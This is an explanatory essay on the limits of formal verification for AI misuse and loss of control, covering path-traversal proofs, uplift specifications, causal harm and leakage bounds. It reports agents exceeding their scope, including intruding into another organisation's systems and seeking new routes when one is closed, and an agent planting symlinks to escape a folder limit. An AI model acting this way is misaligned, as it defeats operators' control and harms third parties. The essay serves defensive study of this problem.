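# Can formal verification prevent AI misuse or loss of control?

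## What formal verification proves, and what misuse and loss of control are

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a written specification in every case the model allows. Engineers have mostly applied it to components where a rare fault is expensive, such as processors, compilers and operating system kernels. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among their priorities. These proofs would show that an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools with little supervision) works only within approved systems, or cannot send more than a set amount of data out of a network. Other researchers want to bound any harm a general agent can do, an approach called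 guaranteed-safe AI.

Whether such proofs can prevent misuse or loss of control depends on what a proof establishes and what those two harms are. Even a very small program can show what a proof establishes.

### A program that may read only one folder

Suppose a program reads files on request but is allowed to read only those inside the folder /home/alice/shared. Each request is a path, a string of names separated by slashes, in which two dots mean "go up one folder". A request for /home/alice/shared/../keys.txt therefore leads to /home/alice/keys.txt, which is outside the permitted folder. *A Simple and Intuitive Algorithm for Preventing Directory Traversal Attacks* (Flanders, 2019) describes this trick, which attackers use routinely.

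*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), a thesis on software analysis, lists a specification, a model and a proof as the three components of a formal verification. A formal verification of this program has all three, as well as a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes without proving.

The specification is the rule:

> For every request *p*, disk state *s* and file *f*, if the program opens *f* in response to *p* when the disk is in state *s*, then *f* is inside the folder.

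A program that refuses every request satisfies this rule, so a useful program needs a second rule about what it must open. The word "inside" also needs a definition, and it is easy to get wrong. If it means "the path begins with the characters /home/alice/shared", then /home/alice/shared-old/keys.txt counts as inside. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) records this kind of mistake in a file server that gives AI agents access to chosen folders. The server could also allow access to files outside those folders if their paths began with the same characters as an allowed folder's path. A proof against the same faulty definition would still have succeeded. *Trusting Computations* (2012) lists a wrong or incomplete specification first among the disclaimers that come with any verified program. The right definition of "inside" compares whole names instead of characters.

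The model is the mathematical stand-in for the real machine. In this one, folders and files form a tree, each file has exactly one place in it, and a path is a list of names that leads to a place. The model leaves out timing, disk faults and other users, and such omissions are normal. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* describes a trade-off in which tools can check either complicated specifications on very abstract models or simple specifications on detailed ones.

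The proof concerns what the program does with a path. Following the method in Flanders, the program reads the path one name at a time and keeps a list of the folders it has entered:

- An ordinary name goes on the end of the list.
- A single dot changes nothing.
- Two dots strike off the last entry, if there is one.

At the end of the path, the program checks whether the list begins with home, alice, shared, and opens the file only if it does. The claim to prove is that after every step the list names the place the path has reached. This holds at the start, when the list is empty and the path is at the top of the tree. Each of the three kinds of step preserves it, so it also holds at the end of a path of any length, and the final comparison gives the right answer.

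Flanders gives his version of the proof on paper. It covers a list of approved files instead of a folder, and he supplements it with an automated tool that explores the code on shortened paths. Formal verification in the strict sense would require a proof checker to accept every step.

### What "for every input" adds to testing

A tester would try a few hundred paths, or use a generator to try a few million. Linux typically accepts paths of up to 4,096 characters, and the number of possible strings of that length has nearly ten thousand digits. Flanders points out that testers cannot think of every malicious path. His example is mini_httpd, a small web server found on some home routers. Its developers wrote a function that removed the double dots from requests, but it still let through paths that started from the top of the directory tree, such as /etc/passwd. The vulnerability was published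 in 2018.

The argument with three kinds of step leaves no such gap, because every path consists only of those steps. It is the kind of proof *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) describes, which shows that "all behaviors of a system" meet a specification. Such a proof costs much more than testing, although Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding tools to bring the cost down.

A proof covers every case, but only within the model. Testing still has one advantage because it runs the real program on a real disk, which can reveal something nobody thought to include in the model.

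### The link that points outside

*TOMOYO Linux* (2026) describes attacks that exploit symbolic links, which are folder entries that make one file or folder appear under another name. Suppose /home/alice/shared contains a link called notes that points to /home/alice/private, and the program receives a request for /home/alice/shared/notes/keys.txt. The program builds its list (home, alice, shared, notes, keys.txt), finds that it begins correctly, and opens the file. The operating system follows the link and returns Alice's private keys.

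Every step of the proof was correct, but it assumed that each file has one place in the tree, and the link gave keys.txt a second one. Flanders begins his theorem by assuming that no path contains a symbolic link, but a reader who saw only the words "proved correct" would not know that. The file server for AI agents had this fault too. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), links within allowed folders could give access to unintended files until the developers released a corrected version in July 2025.

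There are at least two ways to repair the proof. The author can add links to the model and have the program look up where a path really leads. The new proof must then assume that nobody changes the link after the program checks it and before it opens the file. Or the operator can try to make the old assumption true. TOMOYO Linux, an access-control method for the Linux operating system, blocks the creation of a link unless a policy permits it, and can restrict where the link points. The repair matters more when the requests come from an agent that can write to the folder, because it can deliberately create a link that breaks the assumption, which an ordinary user may never do.

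### The trusted base

The trusted base of the folder proof includes the absence of links, the compiler, the processor, the specification itself, and the assumption that the operating system opens the requested file. "Trusted" here means only that the conclusion depends on these things. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-assisted proof in mathematics, states that its trusted base is not expected to be free of bugs.

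Careful projects publish a list of what their proofs assume. *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processors, proves the processor's circuit design correct and so removes it from the trusted base, which still contains about 700 lines of specification, a model of the memory and a model of the external world. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with one of the best-known proofs in the field. The assumptions listed in its *What the Proofs Assume* page include that the hardware is correct, that some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor are correct, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The page says that anyone worried about the result should worry about these assumptions before worrying about the proof checker.

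More proof work can remove many of the assumptions on the list, but not all of them. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems, notes that later work could verify the underlying operating system, but that no formal proof can eliminate the assumption about what an attacker can do. Gekker and colleagues write that verified properties hold "under all possible conditions". As the folder example shows, this has to mean all conditions that the model contains.

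### Other things called verification

The word "verification" has several unrelated uses in discussions of AI. In arms control and proposed AI treaties, it means checking whether a state or company keeps its commitments, by inspection or monitoring. Identity verification establishes that a customer is who they claim to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the word in this second sense when it lists identity checks at cloud providers among the obstacles to an AI system copying itself.

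Engineers also use "verification" in a broader sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as "assessing if the system works as specified", which testing can also do, and treats choosing the specification as a separate task. A company that truthfully says it has "verified" its model may therefore have only run some tests.

### Misuse and loss of control

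Misuse is a person using an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its operators' intent in a way they cannot stop or correct. They differ in who intends the harm and where it happens, and both differences affect what a proof can do.

An example of misuse is someone who wants to poison people asking a chatbot about a toxin, getting usable advice, and acting on it weeks later in a garage. The harm happens after the answer has left the system, through a person, where no verified program is running. The same answer might have gone to a toxicology student and done no harm. It is also unclear how much the answer contributed, since the poisoner might have found the same information in a library. Researchers call this contribution misuse uplift, the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task that comes from access to the AI system, measured against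 a baseline such as the internet alone. The theorem about the folder program covers none of this. It would still be true if the program gave the poisoner a toxicology paper from Alice's shared folder.

Loss of control is harder to define, which makes it difficult to write a specification for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that, under a loose definition, a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails technically counts. It also reports a scale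 from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, running from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, the last being permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common and usable definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that much of the literature never defines control itself.

The definition used here does not cover what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so widely that they stop exercising control themselves. In that case, there may be no single program whose behaviour a proof could address.

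*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes real cases of active loss of control, with agents that built an improvised message board during a developer's internal testing and intruded into another organisation's production systems. A United Nations panel called the largest of the cases disclosed in 2026 an early warning of loss of human control. "Warning" seems about right, since these events fell well short of the permanent loss at the top of Apollo's scale. But the AI system itself carried out the harmful act through software, so there is software behaviour that a proof could cover.

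Bouke's model shows where. At each attempt, the chance *e* that an agent produces an effect outside its approved limits is

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that the surroundings let the attempt succeed. If a proof makes *b* zero for some class of actions, *e* is zero for that class however determined the agent is. Nobody has to prove anything about the agent's goals. Bouke cautions that the two factors are not independent, because what an agent tries depends on what its surroundings offer. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another.

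In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. That figure probably overstates the role of weak boundaries, because failed attempts are less likely to become public incidents. He also summarises an experiment that avoids this problem. Across 1,800 agent runs, out-of-scope effects appeared only when a constraint was weakened and the agent had an opportunity to act, and they disappeared when the experimenters restored the constraint.

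Some cases combine features of misuse and loss of control. For example, a person might tell an autonomous agent to break into a hospital's network, intending the harm but leaving the agent to choose and carry out the steps. A verified rule limiting which computers the agent can contact would stop the attack regardless of where the plan came from, provided the agent runs behind that rule. But a person who runs a downloaded model on their own machine decides which rules apply. And if they ask only for attack code and run it themselves, the harm again happens after the answer has left the system.

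### Questions to put to a claim of proof

*Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) expresses serious concern about manufacturers advertising a critical system as reliable because someone verified it. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, June Andronick similarly warns that downloading seL4 does not give a user a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only particular configurations. She also warns that "verified" does not mean "no bugs".

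Faced with the statement that an AI system is "formally verified", a reader can ask four things:

1. What property does the proof establish?
2. Of which component?
3. Under which assumptions?
4. How far is that property from the harm people fear?

For the folder program, the property is that no file outside the folder gets opened, the component is the code that checks paths, and the assumptions include the absence of links. The fourth answer depends on the harm. The property is very close to the harm of an agent reading Alice's private keys, far from the harm of the agent talking Alice into sending them, and even further from the harm done by the poisoner in the garage.

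## Writing "no misuse uplift" as a specification

Before anyone can prove that a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner no help, someone has to define "no help". AI developers already have rough definitions in their safety frameworks, which commit them to extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the biological thresholds of six large developers are slight variations on one idea. A model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

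### From a phrase to a formula

Take one class of actor, such as people with no training in chemistry, and one task, such as making a particular toxin within a year. Let *p*₀ be the chance that someone in this class succeeds with the baseline alone, and *p*₁ the chance that they succeed with the baseline plus the AI system. Then

*uplift* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

If 5% of these people would succeed without the system and 7% with it, the uplift is 2 percentage points. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework likewise describes measuring uplift with a controlled trial that compares a group with access to the model to a group without it.

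"No misuse uplift" then becomes:

> For every class of actor *c* and every task *t* in scope, *p*₁(*c*, *t*) − *p*₀(*c*, *t*) ≤ *ε*.

Here *ε* is a small number that the specification's writer chooses. Setting it to zero would rule out almost any useful system, because a chatbot that can explain chemistry will help some would-be poisoner at least a little, as a library does.

This looks like something a proof checker could process, but the writer still has to fix what each symbol stands for. The biological thresholds that developers had published by May 2025 show how differently they do so. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

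| Developer | Actor | Task | Baseline | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools | "material" |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 | "significantly" |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass casualty event | None in the threshold's wording | "substantial" |
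| Microsoft (critical level) | An actor with little skill | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | None in the threshold's wording | "significantly" |
| OpenAI (high level) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" |

The choice of actor matters because the same answer can save a trained biologist weeks but be useless to a beginner. The Forum found full agreement only on the need to measure uplift for people with little skill, although Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also had thresholds for experts. The specification must also include the actor's resources. Anthropic's threshold, for example, assumed attackers with funding and up to a year of time.

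The task determines what counts as success. Someone who makes a toxin but never manages to deliver it has succeeded under OpenAI's wording but not under Amazon's. Amazon's wording also includes "reliably", so a single lucky batch would not be enough.

"Access" also needs a definition. It can mean access to the bare model or to the model behind filters that block dangerous questions, and the uplift can be very different in the two cases. Amazon evaluates both, first looking for the limits of what the model can do and then testing its safeguards.

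None of the five thresholds gives a number for *ε*. The Forum acknowledges that words like "significant" leave each developer to judge how much uplift is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. A proof checker can't process "severe" or "meaningful", so someone has to replace each word with a number, and that number can't be derived mathematically.

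### The same increase measured three ways

Subtracting one probability from another, as the formula does, is also a choice. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 20 trained teams (invented numbers) each attempt an attack in one year, all with access to a model.

| | Novices | Trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 20 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.5% | 40% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.7% | 45% |
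| Ratio of the two chances | 1.4 | 1.125 |
| Difference per attempt | 0.2 points | 5 points |
| Expected extra successes | 2 | 1 |

The model helps novices more if uplift is measured as the ratio of success rates with and without it, but it helps trained teams 25 times as much if uplift is measured as the difference per attempt. Novices also account for more of the expected extra successful attacks, because there are so many of them. If the specification limits the difference to 1 percentage point, the model passes for novices and fails for trained teams. Limiting the ratio to 1.2 instead reverses both results.

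The expected number of extra successes seems closest to what the public should care about, but it leaves out how bad each attack is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. If a trained team's attack did three times the damage of a novice's, the one extra success by a trained team would outweigh the two by novices.

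AI can change any of the four factors, but the uplift formula covers only the chance of success. Suppose another 500 novices try because the model exists. At a 0.7% success rate, they add 3.5 expected successes, more than all the extra successes in the table, while the uplift per attempt stays at 0.2 points. A proof that bounded the uplift per attempt would therefore not limit the successes added by more people trying.

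### Whether the model made the difference

A randomised trial can estimate *p*₁ − *p*₀, at least for tasks that are safe to test. But this average difference does not show whether a particular attack would have failed without the model, which is what people will want to know after one happens.

To see why, go back to the case where 5% succeed without access and 7% with it. Each would-be attacker belongs to one of four groups: those who would succeed either way, those who would succeed only with access, those who would succeed only without it, and those who would fail either way. The "only without" group may sound odd, but a model can give confident and wrong instructions to someone who would otherwise have found the right ones in a textbook. The trial measures two sums:

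- either way + only without = 5%
- either way + only with = 7%

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the "only with" group is 2 points larger than the "only without" group. If bad advice derails nobody, the "only with" group is 2% of people. But if nobody would succeed both with and without access, then 5% would succeed only without it and 7% only with it. The trial fits both cases and everything in between. A larger trial doesn't narrow the range, because nobody can watch the same person make the same attempt both with and without the model.

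Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the general results behind both ends of this range. They prove that the average difference an action makes is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For the victims, the harm is the attacks that access enables, and the benefit is the attacks that bad advice derails. The harm must exceed the benefit by 2 points, so it is at least 2%. Their upper bound implies that the harm here cannot exceed the 7% who succeed with access. The model was therefore necessary for between two in seven and all of the attacks that succeed with access to it.

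Even when average uplift is zero, the model may have been necessary for some attacks. Suppose 5% of attackers succeed with access to the model and 5% succeed without it. The model may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have been necessary for every successful attack by people who had it, while causing just as many others to fail who would have succeeded without it. A developer could therefore truthfully claim zero average uplift even if a particular attack would not have happened without the model.

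The right version to use depends on what the specification is for. A regulator who wants fewer attacks in total can use the average, but a court deciding who is responsible for one attack needs the counterfactual claim, which trial data can't establish without further causal assumptions.

### Causal definitions of harm

Researchers have tried to make those assumptions explicit. Richens and colleagues begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Any definition of harm based only on survival rates would therefore fail to distinguish the two treatments. But the second is harmful in a way the first is not, because half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived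 without treatment.

Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a chosen default action:

*harm* = Σ P(*y*\* | what happened) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

Here *y* is the actual outcome, *y*\* is an outcome that might have followed the default action, and *U* measures how well off the person is. The sum is over all possible *y*\*. Cases where the person would have been no better off count as zero, so they cannot offset cases where the person would have been better off. On this measure, the harmless treatment scores 0 and the other treatment scores 0.1.

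To calculate this, someone has to supply a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable's value from its causes and random noise. They also have to choose the default. Richens and colleagues stress that the default need not be "do nothing", since a doctor's action might be compared with a placebo or with standard clinical guidelines. For a chatbot, the default might be refusing the request, or the developer never having released the model, and these two defaults can give different answers.

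Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. They define an event as harming someone if it leaves them below that level and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Changing the default can change whether an event counts as harm, even when the causal equations stay the same. They argue that a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

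The definition is meant to handle cases where a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so a simple test of "would it have happened without this?" implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The solution is to add variables for which cause killed him, then hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not. Under that condition, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

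The same structure applies when a poisoner gets a recipe from one chatbot but would have got it from another a minute later. Under the simple test, the first chatbot's answer did not cause the poisoning, because the poisoner would have had the recipe anyway. But if we hold fixed that the second chatbot supplied nothing, the poisoner would have had no recipe without the first chatbot's answer, so that answer was a cause of the poisoning.

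Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by excluding some causal routes from the comparison, such as the route through what a second wrongdoer would have done. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose which routes to exclude can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that it is intractable except for simple causal models. Beckers and colleagues accept that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but expect real disputes to involve few enough variables to check every possibility.

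Whichever side is right, the definitions are precise enough for a machine to apply to a small case. But somebody must first supply the equations and the default, and for a misuse claim the equations would have to describe the poisoner.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on specifications with a similar comparison built in. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme thesis, gives as an example an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Written as a difference, this is

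P(harm | the system acts) − P(harm | the system does nothing) ≤ *ε*

which has the same shape as the uplift formula. It suits a case such as balancing an electricity grid, one of the applications Ammann has in mind. If the AI controller does nothing, the grid carries on under its existing controls, and engineers can write equations for what follows. If a chatbot does nothing, what follows depends on where the poisoner looks next.

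### The moving baseline

The poisoner may well use another chatbot. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at some task without AI, and 20% succeed with either model A or model B alone. Having both models doesn't raise the rate further.

The developer of model A measures uplift against a baseline like Amazon's, "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Model B is publicly available, so model A's uplift is 20% − 20% = 0. The developer of model B does the same calculation and also gets zero. Both calculations are correct, even though the two models together have quadrupled the success rate.

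Small increases in uplift can also add up when developers release models in sequence. If the limit is 1 point, and each of ten new models adds 0.9 points to what the previous ones made possible, every model passes and the total rise is 9 points. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

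A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI's threshold, for example, compares models with the tools of 2021. If those tools gave novices the same 5% chance, A and B would both show 15 points of uplift. The Frontier Model Forum sees a fixed baseline as a way to avoid a "shifting goalpost", where each new model looks harmless next to the last one while the absolute danger grows. It also warns that a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run. A weak model released in 2030 might fail a comparison with 2021 even though everyone already has better ones for free, and withholding it would protect nobody. The moving baseline does measure the difference that one more release makes.

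The writer could also specify a joint limit that compares having all the models in a group with having none of them. In the example, this correctly gives 15 points. But model A's developer can't prove the joint limit alone, because it depends on what model B can do and on what other companies release later. Publishing a model for download also permanently changes every other developer's baseline, because nobody can recall the copies.

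### What blocks a proof

Uplift compares two courses of events, only one of which happens, but formal verification already handles comparisons like this. Noninterference, for example, is the property that nothing done in one compartment of a computer changes what an observer in another can see. It compares two runs of a system, and researchers have proved it for real kernels.

They could do so because the kernel's code determines what the kernel does in both runs. In an uplift proof, the two runs differ mostly in what happens inside a person and in the world around them. The proof would need to cover how the poisoner reads the answer, whether they notice an error in it, whether the order makes a supplier suspicious, and what the poisoner would have found in the library. Ammann writes that verifying a system requires modelling it first, and nobody has a model of the poisoner comparable to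 a kernel's source code.

A chatbot that gives the same fixed refusal to every message needs no such model. A person who knows about the refusal learns nothing from using the chatbot, so its uplift is zero for any actor and any task. It is the equivalent of the folder program that refuses every request. Bounds on how much information answers can carry are an attempt to extend this idea to systems that do answer.

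The specification needs a model of the actor, which says which people are realistic and what they already know. Without one, the limit would have to hold for every conceivable person, including someone who has the money, the laboratory and the skill but lacks exactly one fact. A truthful answer to one chemistry question could raise that person's chance of success from almost nothing to almost certain, so every system that answers chemistry questions would fail the specification.

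### Agreeing on a model of the actor

One reply is that engineers often work with limits that hold only under an agreed model. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures preventing continued safe flight happen less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers have to calculate this rate, because confirming it by watching one aircraft would take more than 100,000 years.

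A small example shows what the equivalent for misuse could look like. Suppose a regulator and a developer agree that a novice attacker has to complete four steps, and for simplicity that success at one step doesn't affect the chances at another:

1. Find a working method: 50%
2. Obtain the materials: 20%
3. Make the substance: 10%
4. Deliver it: 50%

The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. Suppose they also agree that a chatbot can help only with finding a method. A perfect answer would raise the chance of that step from 50% to 100%, so the chance of success with access is at most 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1%. The uplift is therefore at most 0.5 percentage points. This is a theorem about every possible answer, and proving it doesn't require looking inside the neural network.

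The weak point is the assumption that the chatbot helps only with the method. The Forum notes that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory, which partly supports the assumption. But the Forum also lists help with acquiring materials and troubleshooting laboratory protocols as abilities that developers should test for. If the chatbot can coach a novice through the laboratory work and raise the third step from 10% to 30%, the chance of success with access becomes 3%, and the uplift becomes 2.5 points, five times the limit that the theorem seemed to guarantee.

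The percentages are uncertain too. Murray and colleagues write that there is little data on harm caused by AI systems, so they rely on structured estimates from experts, which they record as ranges and combine by simulation. They point out that the absence of biological weapons attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on that risk.

Even so, I think a conditional limit is more useful than a promise of no "significant" uplift. A critic can point to the third step and ask why the figure is 10%. As Murray and colleagues argue, numbers are also easier to correct, because people can revise a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage if the yearly figures show no change. The formal proof adds little in an example this small, because it confirms only multiplication that anyone can do on paper. It could matter more in a model with hundreds of scenarios, where mistakes in combining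 the estimates are easy to miss. In either case, the limit covers only the actors in the model, so it would not cover a poisoner who is a retired laboratory technician.

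## Proving a limit on what a model's answers reveal

A proof about uplift would need a model of everything the poisoner does after reading an answer. Limits on what the poisoner learns can be proved without modelling those later actions. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of what a user learns and proves limits on it. These limits are probably the nearest thing yet to a provable "no uplift" property for a chatbot's answers.

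### Measuring leakage by belief

Take a question whose answer nobody should learn from the chatbot, such as which of four chemicals completes a recipe. Before using the chatbot, a user gives the right answer some probability, called the prior. Afterwards they give it a new probability, the final belief. The impermissible information leakage is

*leakage* = *final belief* × ln(*final belief* / *prior*)

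The natural logarithm, ln, gives a result in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A user whose probability for one of four chemicals rises from 0.25, a blind guess, to 0.80 has received 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.25) ≈ 0.93 nats.

The logarithm alone would measure only the factor by which belief rises. Belief rises ninefold from 0.1 to 0.9, and also from 0.001 to 0.009, but in the second case the user is still almost as ignorant as before. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief gives 1.98 nats for the first rise and 0.02 for the second. The measure also ignores confidence in wrong answers, because firmly believing in a useless recipe doesn't make a poisoner more dangerous to the public.

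Measuring how a model's answers change an observer's beliefs about a secret can catch leaks that a search for banned words would miss. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), language models wrote short stories after being given a secret word and told not to reveal it. The word never appeared, but the stories' themes and wording still helped a guesser identify it.

### A limit over many queries

A user can ask more than one question, so a useful limit has to cover a series. Glukhov and colleagues imagine a layer of software that can replace the model's replies before the user sees them. Its specification is:

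> For every prior in an assumed set and every choice of *k* queries, the average leakage about the forbidden answer is at most *ε*.

The average is over the randomness in the replies. Checking every combination of *k* queries directly is impractical, so they prove a composition theorem, which builds a limit for the series from a limit for one query. If no single query leaks more than *ε* on average, then

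*leakage over k queries* ≤ *kε* + *D*

where *D* measures how much the replies still depend on one another once someone knows the forbidden answer. If *D* is zero, 100 queries at 0.01 nats each leak at most 1 nat.

But *D* can be large. Suppose the forbidden answer is a one-digit code, the last digit of the sum of two digits that are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If one reply reveals the first digit and another reveals the second, each reply on its own leaks nothing, because all ten codes remain equally likely. Together they reveal the code and leak ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, all of which comes from *D*.

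Glukhov and colleagues show that *D* disappears if the forbidden answer determines every reply or makes the replies independent of each other. These conditions seldom hold in real chemistry. For example, a solvent's boiling point and the temperature of a reaction that uses it are still related when the chemical that completes the recipe is known. A proof for a real chatbot would therefore have to bound *D* as well.

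The theorem covers software that handles each query without looking at earlier ones. This restriction is realistic because a user can open a new conversation for every question.

### Answering only some of the time

The simplest way to meet the limit is to pass on the model's reply with probability *t* and otherwise return a blank. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this works if

*t* = *ε* / (*worst average leakage from one query*)

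or *t* = 1 if the worst case is already below *ε*. If the worst case is 0.93 nats and the limit is 0.01 nats per query, the system can answer about 1.1% of queries, or one in 93. To keep the total at 0.01 nats over 100 independent queries, each query may leak only 0.0001 nats, so the system can answer about 0.011%, or one in 9,300.

The system has to withhold answers at random. If it withheld them only when the true answer was dangerous, the user could infer from a missing answer that the true one was dangerous.

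The limit applies to average leakage, so an individual user can still learn the whole answer. If 10,000 people each ask the worst question once at the 1.1% setting, about 107 of them get the full reply and the others learn nothing. One person who asks 100 times has a 66% chance of getting at least one reply. Their average leakage is 0.61 nats, which is within the theorem's limit of 1 nat, but that gives little reassurance. At the 0.011% setting, the chance of getting a reply in 100 attempts falls to 1.1%.

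This makes the chatbot less useful to honest users. If a blank answer is useless to them, the chatbot keeps only a fraction *t* of its usefulness, which is 1.1% or 0.011% in these examples. A developer could exempt harmless queries, but would then need a filter that recognises every dangerous query by its meaning, which is impossible in general.

A cleverer method might do better than random blanks, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every method that keeps single-query leakage below *ε*. For an honest user with a question of their own,

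*what the user learns* ≤ *ε* + *U* + *P*

*U* is how uncertain someone who knew the forbidden answer would still be about the user's question. *P* is how much an attacker would learn about permissible answers from the reply. The inequality must hold for every forbidden question and every assumed attacker, so the strictest combination sets the limit.

If a toxicology student asks exactly the poisoner's question, *U* is zero and the student can learn almost nothing beyond *P*. If someone asks how detective novels use the same toxin, *U* is large and the limit hardly matters. In an intermediate case, a student's question might have four equally likely answers, which leaves ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats to learn, and the forbidden answer would narrow them to two. Then *U* is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. If *P* is zero, the student can learn at most 0.70 nats, about half of what they wanted to know.

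### Whose beliefs count

The figure of 0.93 nats assumed a user who initially gives the answer a probability of 0.25. A reply that reveals the answer completely raises that probability to 1, so it leaks ln(1 / *prior*) nats, which depends only on the user's starting probability.

| Prior belief in the right answer | Leakage from a full reveal | Queries answered at a limit of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|
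| 1 in 4 | 1.4 nats | 0.72% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 0.22% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.072% |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 nats | 0.036% |

The leakage grows slowly, but it has no upper limit. To cover a user who assigned the right answer zero probability, the system would have to stay silent forever. Someone therefore has to decide which priors the proof should cover, much as the writer of an uplift limit has to choose an actor and a baseline. The chosen priors become part of the proof's trusted base, along with the list of forbidden questions.

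The measure also gives little weight to what experts learn. A chemist who goes from 90% confidence to certainty gains only 0.11 nats, even if resolving that last doubt was all they needed to build a weapon.

### Why a similar limit works for privacy

Glukhov and colleagues took the idea of random blanks from a survey method for asking embarrassing questions. Suppose a researcher asks 10,000 people whether they have evaded tax. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again, answering "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 20% have evaded tax, about 35% will say "yes". The researcher subtracts the 25 percentage points expected from the second toss and doubles the rest, which gives an estimate usually within 2 percentage points of the true 20%.

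One person's "yes" reveals much less. Tax evaders say "yes" 75% of the time and everyone else says it 25% of the time. An answer can therefore change the odds that the person evaded tax by at most a factor of three, whatever the researcher believed beforehand.

Differential privacy generalises this guarantee. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. The US standards agency, NIST, describes it as relatively mature and says large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully. Its guarantees still need careful reading, and NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge what software vendors promise.

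Privacy protections have a clear unit to protect, the individual. NIST says the technique measures the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The survey also works because the researcher wants to know about the whole group, while the secret concerns one person, so the noise averages out. Averaging doesn't help in the chemistry case, because the student and the poisoner may need the same fact.

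A developer also can't count the records that contain dangerous knowledge. One step in making a toxin may appear in hundreds of papers, and a capable model might work it out from general chemistry even if a developer removed them all. Differential privacy would do little to keep a model from learning that step, since it allows a model to learn whatever many records have in common.

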